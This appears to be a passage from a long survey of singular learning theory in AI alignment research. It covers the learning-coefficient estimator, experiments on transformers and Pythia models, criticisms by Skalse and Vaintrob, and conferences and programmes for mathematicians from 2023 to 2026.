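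To compute λ̂, one perturbs the weights around w*, measures how much the loss rises on average, and multiplies by nβ. For a single parameter with loss w², the perturbed values follow a bell curve in which w² averages 1/(2nβ), so λ̂ = 1/2, the correct value. With loss w⁴ the same calculation gives 1/4, and a parameter that doesn't affect the loss adds nothing. With a million data points, nβ is about 72,400. If perturbing the weights then raises the average loss by 0.001, λ̂ is about 72, the value for a regular model with about 145 parameters.

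The remaining problem is to sample from the flattened posterior. The researchers used stochastic gradient Langevin dynamics (SGLD), which is roughly ordinary training with noise and the spring added. Starting from w*, each step changes the weights by

(ε/2) [−nβ∇L(w) + γ(w* − w)] + random noise of variance ε

where ∇L(w) is the slope of the loss on a small random batch of data and ε sets the step size. The slope pushes the weights towards lower loss, the spring pulls them back to w*, and the noise makes them wander. A step costs about as much as a step of training, which makes the method affordable for large networks.

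### Checks against known values

Testing λ̂ requires networks whose learning coefficient, λ, is already known, and there are few of these. Lau and colleagues used deep linear networks, which just multiply their input by one matrix after another. Miki Aoyagi had recently derived a formula for λ in these networks, based on the layer widths and the rank of the matrix the network has to learn. According to the formula, λ tends to fall as these networks get deeper, even though they have more parameters.

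The team generated random networks in six size classes, from about a thousand parameters to about a hundred million, and reported 545 of them. In the largest class it ran 54 networks with up to 40 hidden layers, took 50,000 sampling steps for each, and kept only the last tenth. The estimates followed Aoyagi's values closely across the whole range, even when the researchers started from a solution found by SGD instead of the exact one.

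This is a strong check, but it covers a favourable case. The data came from a network of the same kind as the model, so the model could represent the truth exactly and the theory's conditions held automatically. Aoyagi's formula also gives the global coefficient, which is the lowest local coefficient among the best solutions, and the researchers weren't certain that the solutions they measured had that coefficient. The proof also has a gap, because they showed that λ̂ estimates a learning coefficient for the model with the spring attached, but only conjectured that this equals the true local coefficient for suitable γ.

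They then tried the estimator on ResNet18, a standard image-recognition network, trained on small photographs. Higher learning rates, smaller batches and more momentum all gave a lower λ̂ and better accuracy on new images, even where the training loss had fallen to zero and so no longer differed between networks. The true λ of ResNet18 is unknown, so these estimates can only be compared with each other, and only at the same sampler settings.

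### Where the estimate goes wrong

The step size, ε, causes the most trouble. If it's too small, the weights don't have time to spread out and λ̂ comes out too low. If it's too large, numerical errors raise λ̂ or make the run diverge. Lau and colleagues recommended a diagnostic for choosing ε and had to retune the sampler for each class of network. They also warned against counting samples before the loss stops rising, because even a slow upward drift can mean a serious underestimate.

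If the spring is too stiff, it outweighs the loss and the samples reflect almost nothing but the spring. A spring that is too loose may let the weights move into a region with lower loss than w*, which can make λ̂ negative even though the true coefficient is always positive.

*Almost Bayesian* mentions a related difficulty with the word "local". One has to choose the size of the neighbourhood, and a neighbourhood's coefficient is the smallest among its points. A larger neighbourhood may therefore include a more degenerate solution and have a lower coefficient.

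Even with a perfect sampler, the estimate can approach the right value slowly as n grows when the multiplicity m is above 1. For the cross-shaped example K = w₁²w₂², the true λ is 1/2. Without a spring, and using the exact expected loss, the formula gives about 0.36 at n = 1,000 and 0.42 at n = 1,000,000. Comparisons between networks may still hold despite such errors, but it would be unwise to treat λ̂ as an exact invariant of a real network.

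### Stages in small transformers

Chen and colleagues used the estimator in their 2023 study of the toy model of superposition. As the loss fell in steps, λ̂ rose in steps, and Lau and colleagues described the two curves as staircases in opposite directions. The agenda's conjecture about training and Bayesian phase transitions requires this pattern.

The next test was on small transformers. In *Loss Landscape Degeneracy and Stagewise Development in Transformers* (2024), Hoogland, George Wang and four co-authors estimated λ at checkpoints throughout training. According to Carroll, one of the four, they found that the ability to learn from the prompt emerges in discrete, interpretable stages, and that researchers can detect these stages from the geometry of the loss without knowing in advance what to look for.

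That supports the agenda's practical claim that λ̂ can show when something is changing inside a network. It gives less support to the theoretical claim, because the local learning coefficient is defined only at a local minimum of the loss, and a network mid-training usually isn't at one. The researchers acknowledged this, noted that the formula still gives a number there, and relied on Chen and colleagues' finding that the number behaves sensibly in the toy model. Their curve is therefore an empirical index of development, and a boundary in it doesn't show that a posterior would have jumped there.

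Dividing training into stages also doesn't show how much of a network's structure forms at the boundaries between them. If most of it forms gradually within the stages, the agenda fails in the first of the ways its authors listed. The 2024 experiments made the "phase transition" picture plausible for a few abilities in small models, and *Math for AI safety* still presents that picture to mathematicians, with λ̂ jumping at discrete moments as new structure forms.

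*Differentiation and Specialization of Attention Heads via the Refined Local Learning Coefficient* (2024) introduced versions of λ̂ for parts of a network, such as a single attention head, one of the components a transformer uses to move information between words. To compute λ̂ for one head, researchers perturb only that head's weights and hold the others fixed. In small models whose mechanisms researchers already knew, the refined estimates separated heads with different roles.

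### From measuring structure to shaping it

From a single number per component, researchers can tell that something changed, but hardly what. From 2025 they put more effort into susceptibilities, a concept from physics. The magnetic susceptibility of a metal measures how strongly it becomes magnetised in a weak field. In a neural network, the "field" is a small change in the training data, such as slightly more computer code, and the susceptibility measures how much some property of a component would shift in response. Researchers can estimate this shift without retraining the network, because to a first approximation it is proportional to a covariance that they can compute from samples around the existing weights.

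Gordon, Baker and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Spectroscopy*, applied this to Pythia-14M, a language model with 14 million parameters from a public series made for research. They grouped the patterns in text by the responses they provoked and found 510 clusters that people could interpret, some of them universal in language and others peculiar to the training data. About half, 50.8%, matched features that sparse autoencoders find. (These are auxiliary networks that interpretability researchers train to split a model's activity into separate concepts.)

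The overlap is reassuring, since the two methods start from different information. The other half could be structure that autoencoders miss or clusters that only look meaningful. The detailed results also come from a tiny model. The researchers checked that the same clusters stay coherent under susceptibilities from models of up to 1.4 billion parameters, but this doesn't show what a new search in those models would find.

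In *Patterning*, Wang and Murfet (2026) then ran the calculation backwards, using how a network responds to changes in its data to find the change that would produce a desired effect. They first reweighted a small language model's training data along one of the main directions of response they had measured. Reweighting one way made the induction circuit form earlier, and reweighting the other way made it form later. In a second experiment, they trained networks to judge whether parentheses balance, a task that two different algorithms can solve. They could select which algorithm the network learned by choosing data according to its effect on each algorithm's λ.

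The parentheses experiment is the closest in this line to the alignment problem as Pepin Lehalleur and colleagues had framed it in *You Are What You Eat*, because Wang and Murfet could choose between two solutions that fit the same data. But they knew both algorithms beforehand, the task was artificial, and they intervened only once, at the start of training. Their derivation also assumes that SGD finds the solutions that a Bayesian posterior would favour.

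By 2026 other researchers had applied λ̂ and related methods to much larger networks. They had used them on Pythia models of up to 6.9 billion parameters and on a 9-billion-parameter reward model (a network that scores another model's answers), according to *Bridging Singular Learning Theory and Mechanistic Interpretability at the Billion-Parameter Scale* (Ji, Wang and Sun, 2026). Another 2026 paper, on stagewise reinforcement learning, extended the theory from models that predict to agents that act, replacing the loss with regret (the reward an agent misses by not acting optimally).

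### Skalse's objection: does the theory explain generalisation?

Joar Skalse, who had worked on generalisation in neural networks some years earlier, attended the June 2023 summit and came away unconvinced. That November he published *My Criticism of Singular Learning Theory* (Skalse, 2023), the best-known criticism of SLT from within the alignment community. He accepted Watanabe's theorems but denied that they explain why neural networks do well on data they haven't seen.

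A network with 500,000 parameters, trained on 50,000 images of handwritten digits, usually recognises new digits well. Yet it could also fit the training images with a function that gets new ones wrong, and there are more such functions than ones that generalise well. Something must bias training towards simple functions. Skalse took SLT's explanation to be that the posterior favours a low λ, that a low λ means a simple function, and that simple functions generalise. He thought the link between low λ and simplicity was unjustified, because λ depends on how a model encodes its functions. One could build a model in which the complicated functions have the lower λ.

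His own example had 15 parameters and learned polynomials of degree four. The parameter settings that commenters discussed show how it works:

f(x) = θ₁ + θ₂θ₃x + θ₄θ₅θ₆x² + θ₇θ₈θ₉θ₁₀x³ + θ₁₁θ₁₂θ₁₃θ₁₄θ₁₅x⁴

Given the single data point (1, 1), both the constant function 1 and the function x⁴ fit. Skalse argued that such a model prefers the complicated solution. In fact it doesn't. With enough different inputs to fix all five coefficients, each coefficient contributes exactly 1/2 to λ whether or not its true value is zero, so λ is 5/2 for both functions. They differ only in multiplicity, 11 for the constant and 7 for x⁴, which slightly favours the constant. (With only the one data point, λ is 1/2 at every setting that fits.)

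But the principle is right, and Lau and colleagues later supplied an example that works, partly in response to him. Their model has one parameter w between 0 and 1:

f(x, w) = w⁸f₁(x) + (1 − w⁸)f₂(x)

Let f₁ be a simple function, such as one that returns its input, and let f₂ be a huge table of random values. If the true function is f₁, the best w is 1, the loss is quadratic near it, and λ = 1/2. If the true function is f₂, the best w is 0, the loss grows only as w¹⁶, and λ = 1/16. By the standard of SLT, the random table is the simpler of the two for this model.

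Murfet gave the most useful answer, in the discussion under *My Criticism of Singular Learning Theory*, by separating two questions. The first is how a model with far more parameters than data can generalise, when criteria such as BIC seem to rule it out. Murfet thought SLT came close to answering this, apart from doubts about the infinite-data limit, the theory's technical conditions, and the difference between a posterior and SGD. The second is why neural networks in particular generalise on the data people care about. He agreed that SLT doesn't yet answer this. At most, it reduces the question to why their λ is low on natural data. Skalse replied that this was exactly his criticism.

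Murfet went further. He had noticed people at the Berkeley meeting who believed that SLT had already answered the second question, or who vaguely thought it showed more than it does. He wrote that the introductory posts did the science a disservice insofar as they misled people. These posts included Hoogland's, with its title about "one weird trick", and Carroll's, on why neural networks obey Occam's razor. Carroll defended his title by saying that almost nobody had heard of the theory and he needed readers' attention. So at least some participants arrived at or left the first workshop overestimating what the mathematics had achieved, which is relevant to why they took an interest.

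The stronger version of the claim is still made. One summary of *Singular Learning Theory and AI Safety*, a talk by Hoogland (2025) that the research organisation FAR.AI put online, opens with the statement that the theory "explains why neural networks generalize". Murfet had claimed less two years earlier.

Other replies defended SLT more fully. Patrick Forré, a professor in Amsterdam, objected to Skalse's statement that SLT ignores how a model maps parameters to functions. He argued that λ depends on that map, together with the true distribution and the prior. This is correct, but it doesn't explain what is special about the maps of neural networks, the gap that Kosoy pointed to a year later.

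One commenter sketched how this might work when a network with four hidden units learns from data generated by a network with three. The spare unit gives the larger network extra ways to change its weights without changing its output, so λ is lower than it would be if the true function needed all four units. Skalse answered that this more or less assumes that the world resembles a small neural network. That is true, but perhaps every explanation of generalisation has to assume something about the world.

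Skalse's own explanation resembled the counting argument that a reader had raised under Carroll's first post. He proposed that simple functions are exponentially more common among random weights, and that SGD picks more or less at random among the weights that fit the data. If so, he argued, the machinery of SLT is unnecessary. Another commenter pointed out that this account has the same gap. By a general theorem, any simple map from parameters to functions must give complicated functions a small share. The theorem also applies to polynomials, which Skalse uses as his example of bad generalisation. Neither side has shown why neural networks do better than polynomials.

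Skalse's second complaint was about the limit of infinite data, where he said classical theory already guarantees that a learner will generalise. Murfet replied that it is an empirical question whether a formula for large datasets is useful at realistic sizes, and that the formula had worked on surprisingly small datasets in the toy model. He considered the question open for language models.

Skalse, though a critic, didn't think the gap between Bayesian learning and SGD was a significant problem, because experiments suggested that gradient descent behaves much like Bayesian sampling. Murfet thought the gap was larger. A commenter who had worked with Nina Rimsky on modular addition, presumably Dmitry Vaintrob, agreed with Murfet. He argued that explaining why networks sometimes memorise the addition table instead of learning the rule requires treating SGD and Bayesian learning as very different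 processes. In 2026 *Patterning* still had to assume there was no gap, so the question remains about as unresolved as it was.

Skalse accepted that SLT might explain sudden changes during training well, and Murfet said that its value for now lay there rather than in solving the generalisation puzzle. This narrows the case for SLT. The belief that SLT had explained deep learning was a poor reason to join the field, but a tool that detects structure can be useful without explaining deep learning.

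### Is it still singular learning theory?

Vaintrob's later criticism is harder to set aside, because it concerns what the researchers are measuring. In *SLT is a thermodynamic theory of Bayesian learning*, he praised the experiments but disputed the label. In his view, the researchers measure thermodynamic quantities, such as free energy, susceptibility and heat capacity, which make sense whether or not a singularity causes them. λ̂ is such a quantity. *Estimating the Local Learning Coefficient at Scale* (2024) notes that one can view the learning coefficient as a heat capacity and the estimation procedure as a way of measuring it.

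His argument starts from the fact that a small change to the loss can remove a singularity. Take the loss w⁴, for which λ = 1/4, and add a tiny quadratic term to get w⁴ + 0.001w². The minimum is now an ordinary one, so strictly λ = 1/2. But the quadratic term matters only when w² is below 0.001, where the loss is around a millionth or less. With far fewer than a million data points, a learner can't resolve that region and behaves as if λ were 1/4. The theorem is true, but it describes what happens with more data than the learner has. Real networks approximate their tasks in many small ways, so their losses should be full of such terms. Vaintrob added that in the worst case the amount of data needed for the theorem to apply could grow exponentially with a power of the number of parameters.

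He gave two cases where he thinks predictions from singularities fail. The first is modular addition. Mean field theory, a method from physics, predicts the Bayesian behaviour of a large network that learns this task, and experiments confirm the prediction. The leading part of the free energy comes from a distribution over the network's many neurons, not from the neighbourhood of any one singular point. Its coefficient can be irrational, whereas λ is always rational.

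The second is the factorisation of a large matrix into two thinner ones, which engineers use to adapt language models with less compute. SLT makes an interesting prediction here if some of the matrix's singular values (the strengths of its independent components) are exactly zero and the others are clearly larger. In real networks, most singular values fall off slowly, roughly as their rank raised to a power between −0.3 and −0.5. At −0.4, the thousandth value is still 6% of the first. No clear gap separates the large values from ones that could be treated as zero, and according to Vaintrob the prediction then gets even the growth rate of the free energy wrong.

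He cautioned that worst cases often don't occur in practice and said he'd be happy to be wrong about the theory's range. He also counted his own study with Rimsky among the results that aren't properly SLT. If he is right, the estimator and the susceptibilities are no less useful as measurements, but a good correlation between λ̂ and a network's development isn't evidence for the singular theory.

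### An outside test at a billion parameters

In November 2026, Ji and colleagues in Los Angeles published a study that bears directly on this dispute. They tested whether the geometry agrees with what mechanistic interpretability finds in a real language model. They chose Pythia-1B, which has a billion parameters and 154 public checkpoints, and a task with a known solution, completing nested brackets such as ( [ ] ).

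They first identified the circuit without using geometry, by removing parts of the network and observing the effect. The circuit had five stages and comprised 26 of the model's 144 attention heads and other components. When they deleted the part of the signal that tracks open brackets, accuracy on closing brackets fell from 61.4% to 14.8%. Deleting random parts of the same size left accuracy at about 60%. They then measured the geometry of all 144 components at every checkpoint.

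The first problem was the sampler, SGLD. At standard settings, it moved each weight by several times its typical size, which changed the model's predictions, so its measurements were no longer local. When the penalty for moving away from the trained weights was strong enough to prevent this, the samples reflected only the penalty. Lau and colleagues had warned of both risks, but no setting seemed to avoid them both here.

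Ji and colleagues therefore restricted their samples to a region in which the model's predictions hardly changed. Within it, the loss was almost perfectly quadratic. Each direction in a component's parameter space then contributes

½ · s / (1 + s)

to λ̂, where s is the curvature in that direction multiplied by a factor that depends on the temperature and the size of the neighbourhood. A strongly curved direction contributes about one half and a flat one almost nothing. The statistician David MacKay had proposed such a count of well-determined parameters in 1992. The leading correction for any departure from a quadratic came to 0.032% of the estimate at a typical setting. The count also never settled on a value. As the researchers lowered the temperature, it went on growing, because the curvatures ran from large to small without a gap.

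This is close to what Vaintrob had predicted. Pythia-1B may still have important singularities, since a degenerate direction also appears flat under this method, and a curvature of nearly zero may be a sign of one. But the measurements didn't need singular learning theory. It's also unclear what earlier estimates on models of this size had measured. Ji and colleagues found that the nonlocal version mostly reflects a trend shared by the whole network. But it isn't just noise, since it followed one learned ability, keeping track of the distance to the last open bracket, which none of the local quantities did.

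The comparison with the circuit gave mixed results. At the end of training, ranking the components by a local estimate of λ matched their ranking by importance fairly well, with a correlation of 0.64. On brackets in natural text, where the researchers hadn't identified the circuit, the correlation fell to 0.16. During training, changes in a component's total curvature had a typical correlation of 0.51 with changes in its importance. But comparing each component's curvature with the average importance of all components gave 0.50, so most of the agreement came from a drift common to the whole model. A measure from ordinary statistics, how much the predictions change when one turns a component's output slightly up or down, had a correlation of 0.97 with importance.

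Pythia-1B also learned to match brackets gradually, and only in part. This is one skill in one model, tested on an artificial task, and the sudden formation of induction heads remains well documented. Still, according to the agenda, cases like this would count against it if they proved typical.

### Where the geometry was needed

It's now possible to say fairly precisely which results depended on algebraic geometry.

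| Result | What algebraic geometry contributed | What else did the work |
|---|---|---|
| Free energy formula | Resolution of singularities, essential to the proof | Probability theory |
| λ for deep linear networks | Aoyagi's calculation | Little else |
| Transitions in the toy model | The formula under test | Counting parameters by hand, sampling |
| The estimator λ̂ | The theorem behind it and the values used to check it | Langevin sampling, tuning |
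| Stages in small transformers | Nothing beyond the estimator | Training runs, interpretability |
| Susceptibilities and patterning | Motivation, and the λ of two algorithms as a target | Covariances, sampling, choice of data |
| The Pythia-1B test | The quantity under test | Curvature, interventions on the network |

The geometry is concentrated in the upper rows. The general formula depends on Hironaka's theorem, and checking the estimator on networks of a hundred million parameters required Aoyagi's calculation. The later experiments needed people who could run samplers, train models and analyze circuits. A geometer who joined in 2024 would have been useful mainly by learning those skills, or by working on theory less directly connected to the experiments.

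The geometry was still useful. Someone could have proposed perturbing the weights and averaging the loss without it, and Lau and colleagues acknowledge that λ̂ closely resembles existing measures of flatness. But the theory supplied the right temperature and scaling, and a reason to expect that the answer wouldn't depend on superficial choices. For example, rescaling the weights of a ReLU network without changing its output changes many measures of flatness but not λ. The theory also gave a scattered group of people a common language and a reason to run these experiments.

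Researchers outside the group have begun to discuss SLT alongside other approaches. In 2023, Skalse agreed with a commenter that SLT was prominent on LessWrong but obscure in academia. By April 2026, *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* listed SLT with several other approaches to a theory of how networks learn, and described the SLT community as pursuing the same goal with different tools.

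Some open problems still need a geometer. Nobody has proved for which values of γ the estimator converges to the true local coefficient. Nobody has a good theory of nearly singular solutions, which Vaintrob's objection and the Pythia-1B measurements both point to. Murfet's reduced question, why λ should be low for neural networks on natural data, has hardly any results beyond linear and very shallow networks.

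## From one theory to many: conferences for theorists, 2024 to 2026

The summit of June 2023 and the events that autumn were all about SLT. From 2024, SLT researchers mostly shared programmes with other groups that use mathematics to study alignment. The first such event was ILIAD, a free conference in Berkeley from 28 August to 3 September 2024. Its organisers announced it for more than 100 researchers, calling its theme "ecumenical" and its goal "finding the True Names of AI alignment". In this community, a True Name is a mathematical definition of a concept such as "goal" or "agent" that still holds when a powerful system is looking for loopholes in it.

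### ILIAD: one track in five

The organisers planned five tracks:

- Singular learning theory, led by Hoogland.
- Computational mechanics, led by Paul Riechers, which studies how much a process has to remember of its past to predict its future. Suppose a source emits 0 or 1 with equal chance, but always emits 0 after a 1. Only the last symbol matters, so an observer needs just two internal states, however long the record is.
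- Agent foundations, led by Daniel Hermann, which uses decision theory, logic, game theory and economics to work out how agents reason, cooperate, believe and desire.
- Causal incentives, led by Tom Everitt, which uses models of cause and effect to find out what an agent has reason to influence.
- "How It All Fits Together", led by John Wentworth, on the field as a whole.

When the organisers announced the conference, 11 speakers had confirmed. Only two of them, Hoogland and Murfet, came from the group around Timaeus. The others included James Crutchfield, who pioneered computational mechanics, and Kosoy and Garrabrant, whose theorems had made sense to Murfet before he thought SLT could help with alignment.

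ILIAD's mix of topics made the field accessible to more kinds of mathematician. A logician has little use for Hironaka's theorem but could start on agent foundations fairly soon. The Amsterdam workshop had a weakness, which was that it could draw a geometer into SLT without any mention of alignment. ILIAD reversed this by giving mathematicians a way into alignment that didn't require SLT. That serves Timaeus's stated mission just as well, and it's a hedge in case SLT's critics are right.

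ILIAD was an unconference, where participants could propose and lead their own sessions. This suits people who already have a research programme. A newcomer from pure mathematics can offer a session on their own subject, but can't easily tell which part of it alignment researchers need. The organisers joked in the announcement that so much freedom can be scary, and also promised plenty of organised sessions.

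### Why Timaeus ran events

In *Jesse Hoogland on Singular Learning Theory*, an interview recorded about two weeks before the Australian AI Safety Forum of November 2024, Filan asked Hoogland whether there would be more events like the 2023 summit. Hoogland said there would, and named ILIAD and the forum. He described events as one part of Timaeus's outreach, which he said was meant to make people familiar with the work so that Timaeus could one day hand its techniques to AI companies, policymakers and other decision-makers.

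A year earlier, Timaeus's founders had argued for outreach mainly as a way to bring senior scientists into the field. The two aims are compatible but require different guests. An event for future users of a technique needs engineers and officials, who will not contribute proofs about γ.

Timaeus's own subject had also widened by then. Hoogland told Filan that developmental interpretability was only one part of applying SLT to alignment. Researchers can also study how the geometry of a single snapshot of a network changes when the data change, rather than following the network through training. This might reveal how the network will behave on unfamiliar inputs. Timaeus was just starting this work, which later produced the susceptibilities.

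### ODYSSEY and a third conference

The second conference in the series, ODYSSEY, ran from 25 to 29 August 2025 at Lighthaven, the Berkeley venue that had also hosted the first. According to Timaeus, its partners were PIBBSS, an organisation that brings researchers from other disciplines into alignment, and Simplex, where Riechers and Adam Shai work on computational mechanics.

ILIAD's organisers kept the four technical subjects from 2024 and added scalable oversight, the problem of supervising AI systems more capable than the people overseeing them. They also added safety by debate, a proposed solution in which AI systems argue against each other before a judge. Participants again led the sessions, so the list of topics doesn't show how much time anyone spent on SLT.

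The organisers gave the conference's size as "100+" researchers both before and after the event, according to the copy of the conference site in Longterm Wiki's *ILIAD Conference on AI Safety and Governance*. The 14 attendees they named included Hoogland, Murfet, Riechers and Shai, as well as people from a wider circle, such as Simon DeDeo of Carnegie Mellon and Andrew Critch, who co-founded an institute for mathematicians a year later.

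ODYSSEY also had proceedings. The organisers planned to peer-review papers and invite featured talks on the accepted ones. The Berkeley summit offered nothing like this. Proceedings matter to university mathematicians, who have to show their departments what a week away has produced. Conference papers still count for less in mathematics than in computer science, so a journal would help more. Iliad, now an umbrella organisation for applied mathematics in alignment, is helping to start one.

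ILIAD planned for 150 to 200 people at its third conference, from 3 to 7 August 2026. If 200 came, attendance had grown by at least half in two years. These figures are the organisers' targets, and they include engineers, philosophers and physicists as well as mathematicians.

### How the subject reached a mathematics institute

Timaeus, the Gradient Institute, the Sydney Knowledge Hub and other groups co-organised the Australian AI Safety Forum at the University of Sydney on 7 and 8 November 2024. Researchers, companies, officials and lawmakers discussed what safe AI might look like in Australia and whether the country could mediate between larger powers, topics that had little to do with geometry.

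One of the forum's sponsors, the Sydney Mathematical Research Institute, linked it to mathematics. The institute's director, Geordie Williamson, was already using neural networks in his own field. He, François Charton, Jordan Ellenberg and Adam Zsolt Wagner had found that training the networks was a flexible way to discover interesting mathematical constructions. Williamson saw AI as one tool among many for a working mathematician.

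A year later the institute hosted a six-week program on AI safety, from 3 November to 12 December 2025, which Williamson organised with Murfet and Susan Wei. The forum shows that Timaeus and the institute were in contact by 2024, but they may have connected some other way, since the Australian mathematics community is small.

In their description of the Sydney Mathematical Research Institute's *Focus Period, ‘Mathematical Science of AI Safety’*, the organisers wrote that many mathematicians want to contribute "but lack a clear entry point". One of their primary aims was to work out guiding questions with people at the forefront of AI development. Timaeus's founders had diagnosed the problem differently in 2023, when they offered SLT as the bridge. If the main obstacle is that nobody has stated good questions, teaching mathematicians another theory will not remove it.

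The institute's programme has 30 entries. One can sort them roughly as follows, though some would fit in more than one row.

| Subject | Entries | Speakers |
|---|---|---|
| Singular learning theory | 8 | Will Troiani, Edmund Lau, Andy Gordon (two), Chris Elliott, Rohan Hitchcock, Simon Pepin Lehalleur (two) |
| Kosoy's research | 7 | Vanessa Kosoy |
| Idealised reasoners | 4 | Cole Wyeth, Marcus Hutter |
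| Other work on neural networks | 4 | Chris Olah, Susan Wei, Peter Bartlett, one with no speaker named |
| The field, its agendas and policy | 4 | Murfet, Lau, Beba Cibralic, one with no speaker named |
| Cryptography, evaluations and a lecture series | 3 | Shafi Goldwasser, Liam Carroll, Vinayak Pathak |

SLT accounts for 8 of the 30 talks, or 27%. The talk with no named speaker was on in-context linear regression, which SLT researchers had studied before, and counting it would raise the share to 30%. The list is probably incomplete, because it includes Wyeth's first and third lectures but not a second. Either way, SLT was the largest subject but took up less than a third of the programme, even though two of the three organisers were SLT researchers.

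The first two weeks had no talk on SLT, and Pepin Lehalleur introduced the learning coefficient on 9 December, three days before the end. In Berkeley, everything else had led up to that material.

### Two ways to measure complexity

The programme began instead with Solomonoff induction, an idealised method of prediction. It takes every computer program that could have produced the data so far and gives each a weight of 2^(−ℓ), where ℓ is the program's length in bits. A program that is 10 bits shorter than another therefore gets about a thousand times the weight. The method predicts by a weighted vote among these programs. No computer can carry this out, because there are infinitely many programs and no general way to tell which will finish.

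Hutter, of the Australian National University and DeepMind, lectured on AIXI, his theory of an agent that predicts in this way and chooses the actions with the highest expected reward. Wyeth's third lecture was on reflective oracles, which let such agents reason about others as powerful as themselves without paradoxes.

Lau's talk two weeks later connected this to singularities. He spoke about minimum description length, the principle that the best model is the one that lets you transmit the data in the fewest bits, including the bits needed to describe the model. You send the parameters first, then the data encoded using them. In a regular model with d parameters, sending the parameters to a useful precision takes about (d/2) log₂ n bits. Lau and his co-authors showed that singular models have a code in which λ replaces d/2.

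For the earlier model with ten parameters and λ = 4,SLT's singular formula gives about 80 bits for the parameters at a million data points, compared with about 100 from the regular formula. The difference comes from the volume law, because a larger region of good parameters takes fewer bits to specify.

Both theories thus measure simplicity by description length, one for programs and the other for points in parameter space. In his talk, "Programs as Singularities", Troiani tried to bring the two closer. He embeds Turing machines, the standard mathematical model of a computer, in linear logic, where one can ask what happens when a program's code changes infinitesimally. The algorithm's structure then appears as geometry, and a Bayesian posterior could in principle favour one algorithm over another that gives the same answers. This develops the July 2023 agenda's comparison between training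 and proofs, though still for Turing machines rather than neural networks.

### What was new for a geometer

On the last day, Pepin Lehalleur discussed what lies beyond the learning coefficient λ. He said in his abstract that he would largely sidestep the implications for deep learning. One of his three topics was the smaller terms in Watanabe's description of the posterior, which depend on finer features of the singularities than λ. Researchers need to understand these terms to put the susceptibilities on a firm theoretical footing. Another was how the geometry of K reflects the structure of the data-generating process, which SLT itself does not cover.

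The third was a "dynamical" reading of λ through jet schemes, which describe short paths through a singular point. Let a parameter move along a path

w(t) = a₀ + a₁t + a₂t² + … + a₇t⁷

and ask how many of the eight coefficients must be zero for K(w(t)) to have no term below t⁸. If K = w², then w(t) must start at t⁴, so the first four coefficients vanish. Four out of eight is 1/2, which is λ for an ordinary minimum. If K = w⁴, it is enough for w(t) to start at t², so only two coefficients vanish, and 2/8 = 1/4 is again the right value. For the cross, K = w₁²w₂², each of the two coordinates has its own eight coefficients. Four of these sixteen must vanish, and one can divide the four between the coordinates in several ways. Dividing the four conditions by the power of t, which is 8, again gives λ = 1/2. The flatter the minimum, the fewer conditions a path must meet to stay close to it.

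A geometer who has worked on jet schemes could follow all of this and perhaps add to it. The second topic matters most for alignment and has the fewest results.

Hitchcock took up a weakness of the experiments. Samplers such as SGLD seem able to measure the geometry around very large networks, which he called poorly understood and in several respects surprising. He asked how long a sampler takes to leave a neighbourhood, and derived formulas for two special classes of loss. A sampler that leaves too early no longer measures the local geometry, a problem Ji and colleagues ran into a year later at a billion parameters. Hitchcock's question is also close to the one Kosoy's review of the agenda raised about running times. It requires probability theory as much as geometry, so it suits mathematicians with no experience of resolving singularities.

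### Rival theories in the same room

Kosoy's entries formed a lecture course of their own. In two of them she argued that, outside toy problems, a learner's hypotheses almost never include the exact truth, because the world is too complicated. This problem also limits SLT, whose theorems are cleanest when the model can represent the truth exactly.

Her remedy uses imprecise probability, in which a learner keeps a set of distributions and judges each action by the worst of them. If you know only that a coin's chance of landing heads is between 0.4 and 0.7, a ticket that pays $1 on heads is worth 40 cents to you, and one that pays $1 on tails is worth 30 cents. Together the tickets always pay $1, and their separate values add up to 30 cents less because you don't know the coin's exact chance of heads. The learner can get useful guarantees even if the true distribution is never among its guesses,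 as long as some of its partial descriptions of the world are right.

She also spoke on algorithms that learn complicated patterns efficiently, on agents whose choices others can predict, and on how an agent's goals could refer to the real world and not just to its own inputs. Her final lecture, on 12 December, was part of a pure mathematics institute's programme. In it she called unaligned superintelligence the greatest danger facing civilisation and said that avoiding it would take rigorous conceptual breakthroughs.

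Olah, a co-founder of Anthropic who leads its interpretability team, described how his group looks for the mechanisms inside neural networks. He was the clearest example of an expert at the forefront of development who could tell mathematicians what practitioners need.

Bartlett, of UC Berkeley, lectured on gradient descent with steps so large that the loss oscillates at first. For the loss ½hw², a step of size η multiplies w by 1 − ηh. If ηh is 0.5, w halves each time. If ηh is 1.5, w jumps to the other side of the minimum but still gets closer to it. If ηh is above 2, w moves further from the minimum with every step. Classical theory therefore recommends small steps, but larger ones often work better in deep learning. Bartlett presented results on why an unstable early phase can help. SLT doesn't cover this aspect of training because it studies the posterior, which has no step size.

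Goldwasser, a cryptographer, addressed how to verify AI outputs. In an interactive proof, a weak verifier questions a powerful and possibly dishonest prover, and can catch a false claim without redoing the prover's work. This resembles supervising an AI system more capable than its overseers, and the theorems about interactive proofs are decades old.

### What came out of Sydney

Two papers closely match talks in the programme. Lau's results on description length appeared in October 2025 as a preprint, which Timaeus lists as *Compressibility Measures Complexity*. Elliott's talk on reinforcement learning corresponds to the 2026 paper on the regret landscape. Neither project began in Sydney, since the preprint came out before the focus period and Elliott presented experiments that his team had already done. The papers therefore show what the SLT group brought with it, but give little evidence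 of whether any visitor took up a new problem.

A year is also short for pure mathematics, where a first paper in an unfamiliar field can take longer. The guiding questions would be a quicker test, because mathematicians who weren't there could have started from a good list. The programme includes a session on 8 December called "Making sense of alignment agendas", but the institute's account of the period contains talks and abstracts and no list of questions. The recordings, which include Hutter's and Bartlett's lectures, are the most reusable product so far.

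The focus period still had two advantages over the Berkeley summit. It gave people six weeks in person instead of one, which was enough time to hear about a problem, try it and come back with better questions. The host was also an institute that mathematicians visit anyway, so participants didn't have to justify a sabbatical at an AI safety event to their heads of department.

### Courses and residencies

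By 2026, mathematicians who wanted to go further could choose from several longer programmes. Iliad started a month-long Intensive that introduces alignment to people with strong backgrounds in mathematics, theoretical physics or theoretical computer science. Lang, Udell and Gietelink Oldenziel released its lecture notes and exercises, with solutions, as *The Iliad Intensive Course Materials*. Iliad also started a three-month Fellowship for mentored research and, with PIBBSS, offered a residency for established researchers.

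| Programme | Length | Support | Intended result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Iliad Intensive | A month, or three weeks in August 2026 | $5,000 | A broad grounding, and for the best students a way into the Fellowship |
| Iliad Fellowship, autumn 2026 | Three months | $6,000 a month | Original research |
| PIBBSS and Iliad residency | Six weeks | A project mentor | A proposal for outside funders |

Iliad scheduled the August 2026 Intensive for the week after its conference, at the same venue, so that attendees who became interested in the field could stay and learn it. The summit had no follow-up course of this kind. The residency goes further. According to PIBBSS, participants build on the mathematics they already know, and Iliad then helps them apply for funding to start a research group or project of their own.

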